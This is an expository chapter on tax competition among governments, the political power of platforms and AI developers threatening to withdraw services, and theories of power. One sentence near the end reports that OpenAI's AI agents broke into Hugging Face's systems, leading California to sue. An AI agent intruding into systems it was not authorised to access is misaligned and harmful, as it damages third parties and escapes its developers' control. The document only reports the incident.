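MB is what one more unit of public services is worth to residents, and MC is what it costs to provide. τ is the tax as a share of what firms pay for capital, and ε is the percentage by which firms reduce their use of capital when its cost rises by 1%. If investors need a return of 8 and the tax is 2, firms pay 10 for capital and τ is 0.2. With ε at 1, the service must be worth at least 1.25 times its cost, so the region's government will turn down a library worth 1.20 for every 1 it costs.

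Every other region makes the same calculation, so they all set the same low tax and go without libraries, yet no capital moves. If they all raised the tax together, capital could not avoid it by moving, its owners would bear the whole tax, and every region would be better off. The model predicts that taxes will be lower than residents would choose if the regions acted together, but not that they will fall to zero.

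The result depends on governments having to tax capital. A region that instead charged each resident a fixed sum would not drive out any capital, but such charges are unpopular. Wilson mentions the common view that one such charge, the poll tax, helped to force Margaret Thatcher from office.

An older theory reached the opposite conclusion. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout argued that competition among local governments is efficient because people can move to the place that offers the taxes and services they prefer. Later economists extended his argument to firms. The two theories differ mainly over what the tax pays for. If the tax pays only for the roads and policing that a firm uses, the region loses nothing when the firm leaves, and competition discourages overcharging. If it also pays for pensions or for the schooling of other people's children, the region has a reason to keep the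 tax too low.

Wallace Oates predicted in 1972 that programmes with no direct benefit to local business would suffer most. Before the New Deal, American states increased spending on roads and schools much faster than on welfare, which fits his prediction. But Zodrow and Mieszkowski found that regions usually spend too little on services to business as well.

### Why small countries cut first

A small country that cuts its tax rate loses little revenue on its existing tax base and can attract much more from abroad. Suppose a small country has taxable profits of 10, a large one has 100, and both charge 30%. If the small country halves its rate and attracts 15 of the large country's profits, its revenue rises from 3 to 3.75.

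| Tax rates | Small country collects | Large country collects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 30% | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Small 15%, large 30% | 3.75 | 25.5 | 29.25 |
| Both 15% | 1.5 | 15 | 16.5 |

The small country gains 0.75 in revenue and the large one loses 4.5. The large country could match the cut to win back the 15 of tax base it lost, but it would then collect only 15 in revenue instead of 25.5. Matching would bring in more revenue than not matching only if more than 50 of its tax base were about to leave, whereas the small country's cut raises revenue as long as it attracts more than 10.

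The two countries together collect 3.75 less than before. The large country could therefore pay 1 to the small country to keep the old rate, and both would be better off. Wilson describes how a central government could achieve something similar by subsidizing the revenue each region raises, but notes that sovereign countries have no strong institution to coordinate them.

The large country would lose less revenue if it offered the 15% rate only to the owners who would otherwise leave. It would then collect 27.75, which helps to explain why governments like tax breaks for particular industries. But officials would have to work out which owners would really leave and which were bluffing.

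Sam Bucovetsky and Wilson each published a formal model in 1991 of how a region's size affects tax competition. In these models a large region's tax lowers the return on capital everywhere, so less capital leaves for each point of tax, and the large region sets the higher rate. If the regions differ enough in size, people in the small one are better off than they would be without tax competition. In tariff wars, by contrast, the large country tends to gain, because it can push down the prices of its imports.

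In *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, Ravi Kanbur and Michael Keen modeled tax agreements between two countries of different sizes that trade across their border. The small country loses if both adopt a single rate between their existing ones. Both gain if they instead agree on a minimum rate in that range, because the large country can then raise its own rate with less fear of being undercut. Size may matter differently within a country. *Tax and the City* presents a model in which growing competition between regions makes cities cut taxes on capital more than the smaller places around them do.

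### Lower rates without lower revenue

The average corporate tax rate in rich countries was close to 50% in 1980. Across a much wider group of jurisdictions, the average fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.2% in 2020 and was again 21.2% in 2026, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026). Yet governments came to rely more on the tax, which rose from an average of 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023 in the same report's data on 135 jurisdictions, summarized in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026).

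Taxable profits would have to rise by about 32% to make up for a cut in the corporate tax rate from 28.0% to 21.2%. Many governments achieved part of this increase by abolishing deductions, so that companies paid a lower rate on more of their profits. Profits also grew faster than wages in some countries. Some self-employed people incorporated their businesses to benefit from the lower rate, which raised corporate tax revenue at the expense of personal income tax. Poorer countries account for some of the change in the average. The OECD reports that corporate tax revenue in low-income jurisdictions rose from 0.8% of GDP in 2000 to 3.1% in 2023, not far below the 3.6% in high-income ones.

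Higher revenue does not rule out tax competition, since governments might have collected more if rates had not fallen. A government competing for mobile firms might also cut the headline rate and recover the money by removing deductions that other firms use.

Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008) provide more direct evidence in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, a study of 21 OECD countries from 1982 to 1999. They distinguish the statutory rate, which affects where a multinational reports its profits, from the effective marginal rate, which accounts for deductions and affects how much it invests. Countries competed over both, but only if they had no capital controls. If governments had merely been copying a fashionable policy, those with controls should have copied it too. Devereux and colleagues attribute almost all of the fall in statutory rates to stronger competition after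 countries relaxed their controls.

That conclusion conflicts with Wallerstein and Przeworski's view that mobility did not convincingly explain the fall in rates. Part of the disagreement may be over whether factories or reported profits move. A tax that exempts investment can keep factories at home, but it cannot stop a company from reporting its profits elsewhere. Swank found that governments cut corporate taxes when investment was low, which suggests a separate mechanism that could operate even if no other country changed its taxes. His data end in 1984, when many countries still had capital controls.

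It is less clear why the average rate stopped falling around 2020. Governments needed money after the pandemic, and in 2021 more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum tax. Britain had cut its rate from 30% to 19% between 2007 and 2017, but raised it to 25% in 2023, the increase that Truss had tried to cancel.

### Profits that move on paper

A company can shift its profit to a low-tax country without moving its factory or cutting jobs. Suppose a drug company makes a profit of 100 in a country with a 30% tax. It transfers its patents to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax and pays the subsidiary 80 a year to use them. Its total tax falls from 30 to 10.

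Estimates of how much profit companies shift in this way vary widely. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), by Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, puts it at 36% of the profits that multinationals made outside their home countries in 2015. The estimate relies on the fact that foreign-owned companies in tax havens report far higher profits relative to wages than local companies do. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson have argued that some statistics used in this field count the same profits more than once, which exaggerates the problem. In 2015 the OECD estimated that governments were losing between 4% and 10% of their corporate tax revenue.

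The OECD's 2026 report still finds companies reporting profits where they do relatively little business, especially in investment hubs. These mismatches are smaller than at their earlier peaks, and the OECD calls the evidence only suggestive, partly because high inflation may have distorted the 2023 figures.

Profit shifting costs a government revenue without threatening employment, so ministers have less reason to fear voters' reaction if they resist it. Instead of cutting the tax rate, they can change the rules about where companies must report their profits.

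### Open economies with large welfare states

Many open economies have large governments, although pressure to tax capital lightly might be expected to keep them small. In *Partisan Politics in the Global Economy* (1998), the political scientist Geoffrey Garrett studied rich democracies from 1966 to 1990. He found that countries with strong left-wing parties and unions kept public spending high as their economies opened, and that their growth did not slow as a result.

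The economist Dani Rodrik found a similar pattern across more than 100 countries in *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998). Countries more open to trade in the early 1960s tended to expand government consumption more over the next three decades. He argued that trade exposes people to shocks from abroad, so they want the government to protect them.

Garrett and Rodrik were mainly explaining the size of government, but the race to the bottom is usually a claim about taxes on mobile capital. A country can cut those taxes and still pay for a large welfare state by taxing wages and consumption. Sweden cut its corporate tax rate from above 50% in the late 1980s to 20.6% in 2021, yet it still collects around 41% of GDP in taxes. Rodrik had warned in *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?* (1997) that mobile capital makes it harder for governments to pay for the protection people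 want. In a 2002 book, Swank found that capital mobility put more pressure on welfare spending in countries such as Britain and the United States than in the Nordic countries, where political institutions gave the welfare state's supporters more influence.

The race-to-the-bottom thesis therefore fits headline corporate tax rates from the early 1980s to about 2019, but not since 2020. It also does not fit total taxation or social spending in most rich countries during the earlier period. This is a mixed result for a left-wing party, because taxes on wages and consumption usually redistribute less from owners to workers than taxes on profits do.

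### Labour and environmental standards

Governments can also compete by relaxing rules, although a firm cannot escape every rule by moving. A factory can escape a local limit on smoke by relocating, but a state's limit on exhaust fumes from new cars applies to every new car sold there, wherever it was built.

David Vogel, a critic of Lindblom, described in *Trading Up* (1995) how strict standards can spread. Carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to meet its strict emissions standards, and more than a dozen other states later adopted them. A company that has already paid to meet a strict standard may even want other governments to impose it, since that raises its competitors' costs too.

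Trade can spread labour protection in a similar way, at least in law. Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash (2009) studied 90 developing countries and found stronger labour laws in those that exported to countries with strong laws, but the link with workplace practices was weaker. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) found evidence of a race to the bottom, in which a country's labour standards fell when standards elsewhere fell. The pattern was clearer in enforcement than in legislation. Both results suggest that governments compete more by failing to enforce laws than by repealing them.

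### The match law of 1912

Early in the twentieth century, American factories still made matches with white phosphorus, which caused "phossy jaw", a disease that destroyed workers' jawbones. Seven European countries signed a treaty against such matches in 1906. Nearly everyone concerned in the United States also favoured a ban, but, as Moss (1994) explains in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, no state wanted to act first because each feared driving its match industry out. The federal government had no power to regulate business within a state.

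But Congress could impose taxes. Reformers from the American Association for Labor Legislation drafted a bill to tax white phosphorus matches at two cents per hundred, and it became law in 1912. The tax came to between 10 and 20 cents on a box that usually sold for about five cents. Manufacturers could no longer sell the matches at a profit anywhere in the country, so they had nothing to gain by moving to another state.

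The reformers had help from the Diamond Match Company, the largest manufacturer, which owned the American patent on a safer substitute. One of the reformers' leaders later said that Diamond began to cooperate only after they documented cases of the disease among its workers, which the company had denied. Smaller companies at first had to accept Diamond's licensing terms, and one of their representatives told Congress that they did so "through fear of impending legislation". Diamond gave up the patent in January 1911, after the reformers appealed to President William Howard Taft. A federal rule ended the competition among states in this case, but the leading firm already had a substitute and could expect its competitors to face the same costs. Congress would probably have found it harder to pass a reform that the leading firm opposed.

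Moss also explains why workers' compensation spread to 40 states between 1911 and 1920 without a federal law. Employers in every state were already liable for many accidents, so the first states to replace lawsuits with insurance did not impose a large new cost on them. Unemployment insurance would have been a new cost, and in 1935 Congress again used a tax to get around the problem. It charged employers 3% of their payroll but cancelled 90% of the charge for those who paid into an approved state scheme. A state could no longer save its employers much money by having no scheme, and every state set one up within two years.

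### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax applies the same idea to countries. It sets a minimum rate of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a German group has a subsidiary that earns 100 in a low-tax country and pays 5 in tax. Leaving aside a deduction for wages and buildings, Germany can collect the other 10. If Germany does not, other countries where the group operates can. The group will have to pay the 10 anyway, so the low-tax country has a good reason to collect it through a domestic top-up tax.

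The United States never adopted these rules, but other countries could still use them to tax American multinationals. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed retaliatory taxes on investors from countries that did so. They dropped the proposal in June, when the G7 group of large rich democracies agreed to exclude American multinationals from the rules.

On 5 January 2026, 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed to a "side-by-side" package on the global minimum tax, announced in the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. The package exempts American groups from the tax's home-country rule and its backup from 2026, but they still have to pay the domestic top-up taxes of countries where they operate (EY, 2026). Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) gives the stated reason for the exemption, which is that American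 law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. No other country had obtained the same status for its companies when the package came out (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026).

The exemption for American groups gives countries that want their investment a reason to charge less tax again. These groups still pay 15% in a country that has a domestic top-up tax, but if a country has none, other governments can no longer collect the difference. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it pools profits from different countries, so high taxes in one can make up for low taxes in another.

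The US government won this exemption for American companies by threatening other countries' investors, using its control of a large market as it had against the Swiss banks. The companies did not have to threaten to leave any country. Business at OECD, the OECD's official business advisory body, welcomed the package partly because it averts retaliatory taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD’s Business Group Says* (2026).

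The package also allows more tax incentives tied to real activity, so governments may compete more through credits for factories and laboratories and less through low rates. The minimum applies only to profits, so governments can still compete by cutting other taxes.

### Tax breaks for data centres

More than 30 American states offer data centres exemptions from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Ohio, which charges a state sales tax of 5.75%, has had such an exemption since 2013. Its Department of Taxation forecast that the exemption would cost $136 million in 2025. The department later put the cost at about $555 million in 2024 and $1.6 billion in 2025, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*. Local governments lost another $166.8 million in 2024. Fortune (2026) explains that the state had based its forecast on past experience, which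 was a poor guide once companies began building data centres for AI.

At a tax rate of 5.75%, Ohio's losses over the two years correspond to about $37 billion of untaxed purchases, roughly the amount of data-centre investment in 2024 and 2025 that its governor, Mike DeWine, called worthwhile. So most of this investment was probably equipment, and much of the money may have gone to manufacturers in other states or countries.

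Legislators had tried to end the exemption in the state's 2025 budget, but DeWine vetoed the change. Signal Ohio reported that in late May 2026, after journalists published the new figures, DeWine told the state's tax credit authority to stop considering new applications after its 1 June meeting while a legislative committee studied the industry. The state Chamber of Commerce and labour unions warned that companies might invest elsewhere. One Republican legislator, quoted by Argus Media, said the legislature had learned the cost only from the newspaper. Until then, legislators had been weighing the possible loss of investment against a much lower figure for the exemption's cost.

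Whether the exemption was worth its cost depends on how many data centres Ohio would have attracted without it. Tristan Rader, a Democratic state representative, thinks companies such as Amazon, Meta and Google can build without such incentives, according to TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’*. In a 2018 review of research on American business incentives, the economist Timothy Bartik estimated that a typical incentive changes the decision of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive it. If the exemption attracted a quarter of the spending, Ohio gave up 23 cents in tax for each dollar of purchases it attracted. If it attracted only 2%, Ohio gave up almost $2.90. Data centres may respond more than the typical firm, because servers make up so much of their cost and many centres can operate far from their users.

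The answer also depends on what other states do. TechRadar reports that Virginia and Georgia each lost almost $2 billion to their exemptions and Texas just over $1 billion. If all these states ended their exemptions together, companies would have little reason to move from one to another, although some might build abroad or build less. A state that ends its exemption alone risks losing projects to the others, the same problem that kept states from banning phosphorus matches.

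Ohio's pause is a limited test of how much the exemption matters. If companies depend on it, they should move projects to other states. But DeWine's term ends in January 2027, and Fortune reports that the tax break could resume under a new governor, so a drop in investment before then might mean only that companies are waiting for the exemption to return.

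## Platforms and AI suppliers that threaten to withdraw a service

If Amazon cancels a data centre in Ohio, the state loses construction work and some tax revenue, but Ohioans can still shop on Amazon. A technology company can also threaten to withdraw the service itself. That would hurt its users, very few of whom work for the company.

Users feel the withdrawal of a service within hours, whereas a fall in investment may take years to raise unemployment. A withdrawal is also easier to reverse, because switching a service back on costs far less than reopening a factory. But the company starts losing money immediately too, unless the part it withdraws earns very little. When a company withdraws a popular service because of a new law, the government has a strong reason to repeal it only if enough voters blame the law rather than the company.

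### Platform power

Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, use the term "platform power" for the political influence of large companies that control how large numbers of consumers get goods, services or information. Like Lindblom's mechanism, it works mostly through politicians' fears, before the company has done anything. But politicians fear the reaction of voters who use the platforms every day, rather than a loss of jobs or investment. Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop investing in their own platforms because of a regulation.

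Culpepper and Thelen think a company has this power only if consumers both depend on it and love it. US Steel did not meet the second condition, and Lego does not meet the first because consumers can manage without it. They cite a survey from early 2018 in which 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while only 39% wanted the government to do it.

An official who drops a rule for fear of upsetting a platform's users is responding to structural power, because the platform does not have to say anything. Uber often went further and used instrumental power, adding a button to its app that let riders protest to their city government. Few companies have so many customers to call on.

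Platforms can also lose these disputes. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions turned the argument about Uber into one about tax evasion by its drivers, and the unions' satirical videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting Free Basics, a free but limited set of internet services. The telecoms regulator, which had complained that the company was turning a consultation into an opinion poll, ruled against the plan in February 2016. Culpepper and Thelen conclude that platform power fails when users see that their interests conflict with the company's, or when they start thinking as citizens rather than consumers.

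This explanation is hard to test, because a researcher can usually decide after a platform has lost that people must have been thinking as citizens. Culpepper and Thelen call their article primarily conceptual and say the phenomenon is too recent for systematic tests. Their comparison of Uber with Airbnb comes closer to a systematic test. Uber's riders mostly vote in the cities where they ride, while Airbnb's guests vote elsewhere, and cities in several countries have regulated Airbnb more strictly than Uber. But Airbnb also takes homes off the local rental market, so mayors might have restricted it even if every guest had been a constituent.

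### Paying for news in Australia

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 was meant to make Google and Facebook pay publishers for news. Any platform the government designated would have to negotiate with publishers, and if the talks failed, an arbitrator would choose one side's final offer. In January 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. It also used its services to lobby Australians against the code, according to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, an interview with Thelen. Google stayed and signed deals with publishers.

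Facebook carried out its threat on 18 February, when it stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news. The block also hit the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities. Five days later the government agreed to amend the bill. The minister would have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers and give it a month's notice before designating it. Parliament passed the amended bill on 25 February, and Facebook restored news the next day.

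Facebook signed deals with several publishers, and the government never designated either company, so neither had to face an arbitrator. The block had also shown that a platform could escape the code by carrying no news. When Facebook's owner, by then called Meta, declined to renew its deals in 2024, the government had no good way to make it pay.

Parliament closed this loophole on 20 August 2026 with the News Bargaining Incentive. It charges search and social media companies 2.5% of their Australian advertising revenue if that revenue exceeds A$250 million, whether or not they carry news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). Companies can reduce the charge by making deals with at least eight news businesses. Each dollar they pay a large publisher cancels A$1.50 of the charge, and each dollar they pay a smaller one cancels A$2.

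A platform that earns A$1 billion from advertising in Australia would owe A$25 million, but it could cancel the whole charge by paying about A$16.7 million to large publishers, or A$12.5 million to small ones. No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the charge. The government expects publishers to receive A$200–250 million a year from deals, or A$350–400 million from charges if the platforms refuse to make deals, according to ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News*.

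A platform no longer saves money by removing news. To escape the charge, it would have to give up almost all its Australian advertising, which makes no sense for a company that keeps even a tenth of that revenue as profit. The platforms did win a concession before the law passed. They persuaded the government to base the charge only on digital advertising, according to *Australia, arriva il News Bargaining Incentive* (2026) by the Italian journalists' union FNSI, which cites the broadcaster ABC. The government raised the rate from 2.25% at the same time. AI services remain outside the law, as AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) notes, although people increasingly get news from them.

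### Paying for news in Canada

Canada passed its Online News Act in June 2023. Officials estimated that it would cost Google about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million. Both companies said they would block news rather than pay. Meta began blocking it that summer. Google kept negotiating and agreed in November to pay C$100 million a year, less than three-fifths of the estimate. Nearly two-thirds of this money goes to print media, according to Western Standard's *Federal government in discussions with Meta over return of news content*. The deal runs until 2029.

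The companies probably chose differently because blocking news harms a search engine more than a social media platform. Thubron's *Australia gives Google, Meta, and TikTok a choice* reports that Meta has long argued that news is a small part of what people see on its platforms. A search engine is much less useful if it cannot find news.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, estimated in *Old News, New Reality* (2024) that Canadian news outlets lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram within a year of Meta's block. Their engagement across all social media fell by 43%, so other platforms did not make up the loss. Meta seems to have lost little, since traffic data from the first weeks of the block showed Canadians using Facebook about as much as before.

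Yet the block did not quickly force the government to retreat. The Observatory found that only 22% of Canadians knew about it a year later, and people who don't know about a block won't press the government to end it. Those who did notice disagreed about whom to blame. During the wildfires of August 2023, the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, accused Facebook of putting profits ahead of safety. A student at a Newfoundland university blamed the law in The Muse's *Let us see the news, repeal the Online News Act*.

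The government became more willing to compromise, mainly under pressure from Washington. In December 2025 the American trade representative complained about the act ahead of a review of the North American trade agreement, according to Global News' *Ottawa, Meta remain in talks to restore news after ban*. Canada had already withdrawn a digital services tax that year under American pressure. By early 2026 officials were holding preliminary talks with Meta, and a spokeswoman for the responsible minister said, "We want news back."

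In November 2026 Meta's head of public policy in Canada said she hoped to restore news by the end of the year as part of a trade deal. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, interpreted this as a pressure tactic. MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) describes a rumoured agreement that would exempt Meta without requiring it to pay anything under the act. The rumour's only source is an anonymous official, and the head of a publishers' association doubted it.

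Geist (2026) argues in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that Canada has already largely abandoned the policy, because its 2026 budget commits about C$1.5 billion of public money to culture and news. Much of that money supports broadcasting and streaming, so the total is a poor measure of what Meta avoided paying. If Canada exempts Meta, the case will resemble the American exemption from the global minimum tax, where companies benefited from their government's control of a large market. It will be weak evidence that Canadian users have power over Canadian politicians.

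### Threats in Austin, Brussels and London

In May 2016 voters in Austin, Texas, refused to repeal a rule that required fingerprint checks on drivers for ride-hailing companies. Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million on the campaign, and both left the city within two days. They returned a year later, after the Texas legislature replaced local rules with weaker statewide ones. Lobbying explains this outcome better than platform power does, because the companies lost the vote among the people who used their service, and most members of the legislature that later sided with them represented other places.

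OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made a much shorter-lived threat. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. European politicians objected, and two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the act in 2024, including duties for developers of general-purpose models such as OpenAI's. OpenAI had also lobbied for milder rules before Altman spoke, so any softening of the text is poor evidence that his threat worked.

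Apple's dispute with Britain began in early 2025, when the government reportedly ordered the company to provide access to backups that customers had encrypted so that even Apple could not read them. In February Apple stopped offering this encryption to new users in Britain. The withdrawal partly helped the government, because Apple can read ordinary backups and hand them over under a warrant. But the order reportedly covered users in other countries too, and American officials objected. In August the American director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the order. Newspapers reported in October that Britain had issued a new one covering only British users.

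| Threat | Classification | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Google search, Australia, 2021 | Withdrawn | Passed an amended law |
| News on Facebook, Australia, 2021 | Carried out for eight days, then partly conceded to | Made it harder to designate a platform |
| News on Google, Canada, 2023 | Conceded to | Accepted C$100 million a year |
| News on Facebook and Instagram, Canada, 2023 | Carried out | Kept the law, but was in talks with Meta in 2026 |
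| Uber and Lyft, Austin, 2016 | Carried out, later conceded to | The city kept its rule, but Texas overrode it |
| OpenAI, European Union, 2023 | Withdrawn | Adopted the AI Act |
| Apple's encrypted backups, Britain, 2025 | Carried out, then partly conceded to | Reportedly limited its order to British users |

In most of these cases the company withdrew one feature or one city's service. Google and OpenAI, which threatened to remove their main product from a large and rich market, both stayed. The list leaves out laws that officials dropped before any company made a threat, so it probably understates these companies' influence.

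### Companies that perform public functions

Google's users in Australia could have switched to another search engine the same day, but a government that has handed part of its own work to a company may find switching much harder. In *Institutional Sources of Business Power*, Busemeyer and Thelen (2020) argue that the usual division between structural and instrumental power leaves out this kind of influence, which they call "institutional business power". When a government delegates a public function to private firms, over time it comes to depend on their continued commitment more than they depend on the state, and it then has to keep them satisfied. Busemeyer and Thelen take their examples from education in Germany, Sweden and the United States.

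In German vocational training, firms teach apprentices alongside public schools. If enough firms stopped taking apprentices, the state would lack the workshops and instructors to replace them. The state's dependence grows as it loses the staff and knowledge to do the work itself. An article in American Affairs argues more broadly that growing use of a firm's products can bias political decisions even without lobbying.

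However, governments do not always grow more dependent on private suppliers. In Belgium, the state extended the role of a few established health insurers. These insurers could coordinate with one another and keep competitors out, and their influence increased. France opened its market to many kinds of insurer with conflicting interests, and its government managed to impose stricter controls years later. A government that buys from several competing suppliers should therefore keep more of its power than one that relies on a single partner.

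### How far governments depend on AI developers

Governments depend on AI companies for investment and for AI models. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres, and planned to spend more than $600 billion in 2026. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. That figure overstates how much growth would disappear without AI, because much of the equipment is imported and, without the boom, cheaper electricity and lower interest rates might have helped other industries grow.

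The companies cannot easily pressure a government by stopping this spending. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. On those figures, Anthropic would still owe more than $400 billion if it stopped developing models, so a threat to stop would not be credible. The article also warns that once the company sells shares to the public, millions of people with pension funds will have a financial reason to oppose any law that slows AI development.

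American agencies also began using the models widely in 2025. That summer the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1. At that price, an agency can easily build its work around a product before it knows what keeping it will cost. But agencies with four suppliers are in a position more like France's than Belgium's.

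Governments made several concessions to the industry in these years, including tax exemptions for data centres. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Opponents had warned that the bill would drive companies out of the state, but Newsom said he objected to it because it regulated models by their size rather than their use. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026 his administration settled for a nonbinding commitment from six AI and chip companies. Fear of losing investment could explain all these decisions, but so could rivalry with China, lobbying and a general dislike of regulation.

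### Governments that acted against AI developers

The American government's treatment of Anthropic suggests that it is willing to upset AI developers. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge temporarily blocked these measures in March. In June two lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst (Noble and McSherry, 2026, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*).

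The Pentagon could act this way partly because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The government's dependence on the AI industry as a whole gave Anthropic little protection. But Trump allowed up to six months for the Pentagon and some other agencies to stop using Claude, which suggests they could not immediately replace even one of several suppliers.

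California has moved towards stricter regulation while its economy has come to rely more on AI. In 2025 Newsom signed a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 he proposed mandatory safety standards, outside oversight and emergency authority for the state to shut down AI systems. Two days earlier the state's attorney general had sued OpenAI because in July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found.

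If fear of losing investment had been the main reason for Newsom's 2024 veto, he should have been even more cautious in 2026. The Hugging Face attack and that month's elections, in which many voters backed candidates who favoured AI safety, probably made regulation more attractive. Culpepper and Thelen would say that Californians were thinking as citizens. But the proposals are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to deal with any companies that threaten to leave.

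Some developers have asked for regulation. In a letter dated 15 October, Anthropic told Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). Anthropic also wanted independent auditors inside leading companies and public risk reports at least every six months. In its own recommendations five days later, OpenAI supported auditors and shutdown controls but not court orders.

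A company can make such a request and still be powerful. The Diamond Match Company supported a tax on phosphorus matches when it already had a substitute, and a developer that already pays for safety testing may want its competitors to pay too. Companies that expect a law may also support a version they find acceptable. Still, a court order could stop Anthropic from releasing a model or even using it internally, which is a large power to offer a government just to burden competitors.

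A government with the power to shut down AI models could withdraw the service even if the developer objected. Officials might still hesitate to use that power once hospitals, businesses and their own departments relied on the model, because voters would know to blame them for the disruption.

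## Whether power needs intention

Uber added a protest button to its app to change what city governments did. The cannery owner had no such intention when a council dropped its water levy for fear of losing him. Whether he had power over the council depends partly on how we define power.

### Power as getting what one intends

In "The Forms of Power", a chapter of his book *Power* (1938), Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects". Roughly, someone who achieves many of his aims has more power than someone who achieves few. The comparison fails when people succeed at different things. If two painters both want to paint well and get rich, and one only paints well while the other only gets rich, we cannot tell which has more power.

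The sociologist Dennis Wrong later adapted this definition, describing power as the capacity of some people to produce intended and foreseen effects on others. He kept the requirement of intention because people constantly affect one another just by living together. A woman who repaints her house may lead her neighbour to repaint his, and if that counted as power, the word would cover most of social life.

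On Russell's definition, the cannery's owner had no power over the levy, because he had no intentions about it. On Wrong's definition he may have had power, since a capacity can exist without anyone using it, and he might have been able to defeat the levy on purpose if he had known about it.

### Power without intention

The philosopher Peter Morriss treats power as an ability, which its owner may never use. A strong swimmer still has the ability to swim while she is sitting on the beach. Morriss distinguishes ability from "ableness", which is what someone can do in their present circumstances. A company with plenty of cash has the ability to build a factory abroad, but it lacks the ableness if exchange controls keep its money at home.

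Morriss also warns against equating power with the resources that produce it, a mistake he calls the vehicle fallacy. The political scientist Keith Dowding replies that this is not a fallacy if researchers measure resources relative to what other people have. For example, a lender with a billion dollars has little power over a government if ten other lenders would also lend to it.

In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) argue that power does not require intention. Investors who close a plant put people they have never met out of work. The investors cannot have intended effects they did not know about, but Lukes and Haglund see no reason to conclude that those effects were beyond the investors' power. They also count failures to act, such as the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto protocol on climate change. To avoid counting everything that anyone fails to do, they include a failure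 to act only if the person could have acted and we could hold them responsible for not acting.

This brings moral judgement into the definition of power. A socialist and a libertarian could agree on every fact about a plant's closure and still disagree about whether its owner exercised power, because they disagree about what the owner owed the workers. Lukes and Haglund accept this, and argue that narrower definitions depend on value judgements too.

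The political economist Susan Strange used "structural power" more broadly than most writers on business do. In a passage quoted by Gwynn in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, she defines it as the power to shape the structures of the world economy in which states and firms must operate. This power comes from control over security, production, credit and knowledge. American control of the dollar system, which helped prosecutors ruin the Swiss bank Wegelin, is control over credit in her sense.

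Strange's definition does not mention intention. The Federal Reserve may raise interest rates only to reduce American inflation, but this also raises costs for governments that borrow in dollars. But she also calls structural power the power to decide how things shall be done, which fits a central bank much better than a crowd of unconnected investors.

### Lucky capitalists

Dowding argues that capitalists often get what they want through luck. He builds on the political theorist Brian Barry, who defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction you want, even against resistance. If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

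In the passages that Lukes and Haglund quote, Dowding's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An actor has social power if it can deliberately change other people's incentives.
2. Elected governments do not move to socialism, because they have to face voters again before any benefits could arrive.
3. Capitalists therefore keep the system they want without having to do anything to the government.
4. People who get what they want without acting are lucky. If their position in society makes this predictable, they are systematically lucky.
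5. So the fact that governments serve capitalists' interests is not, by itself, evidence that capitalists have power.

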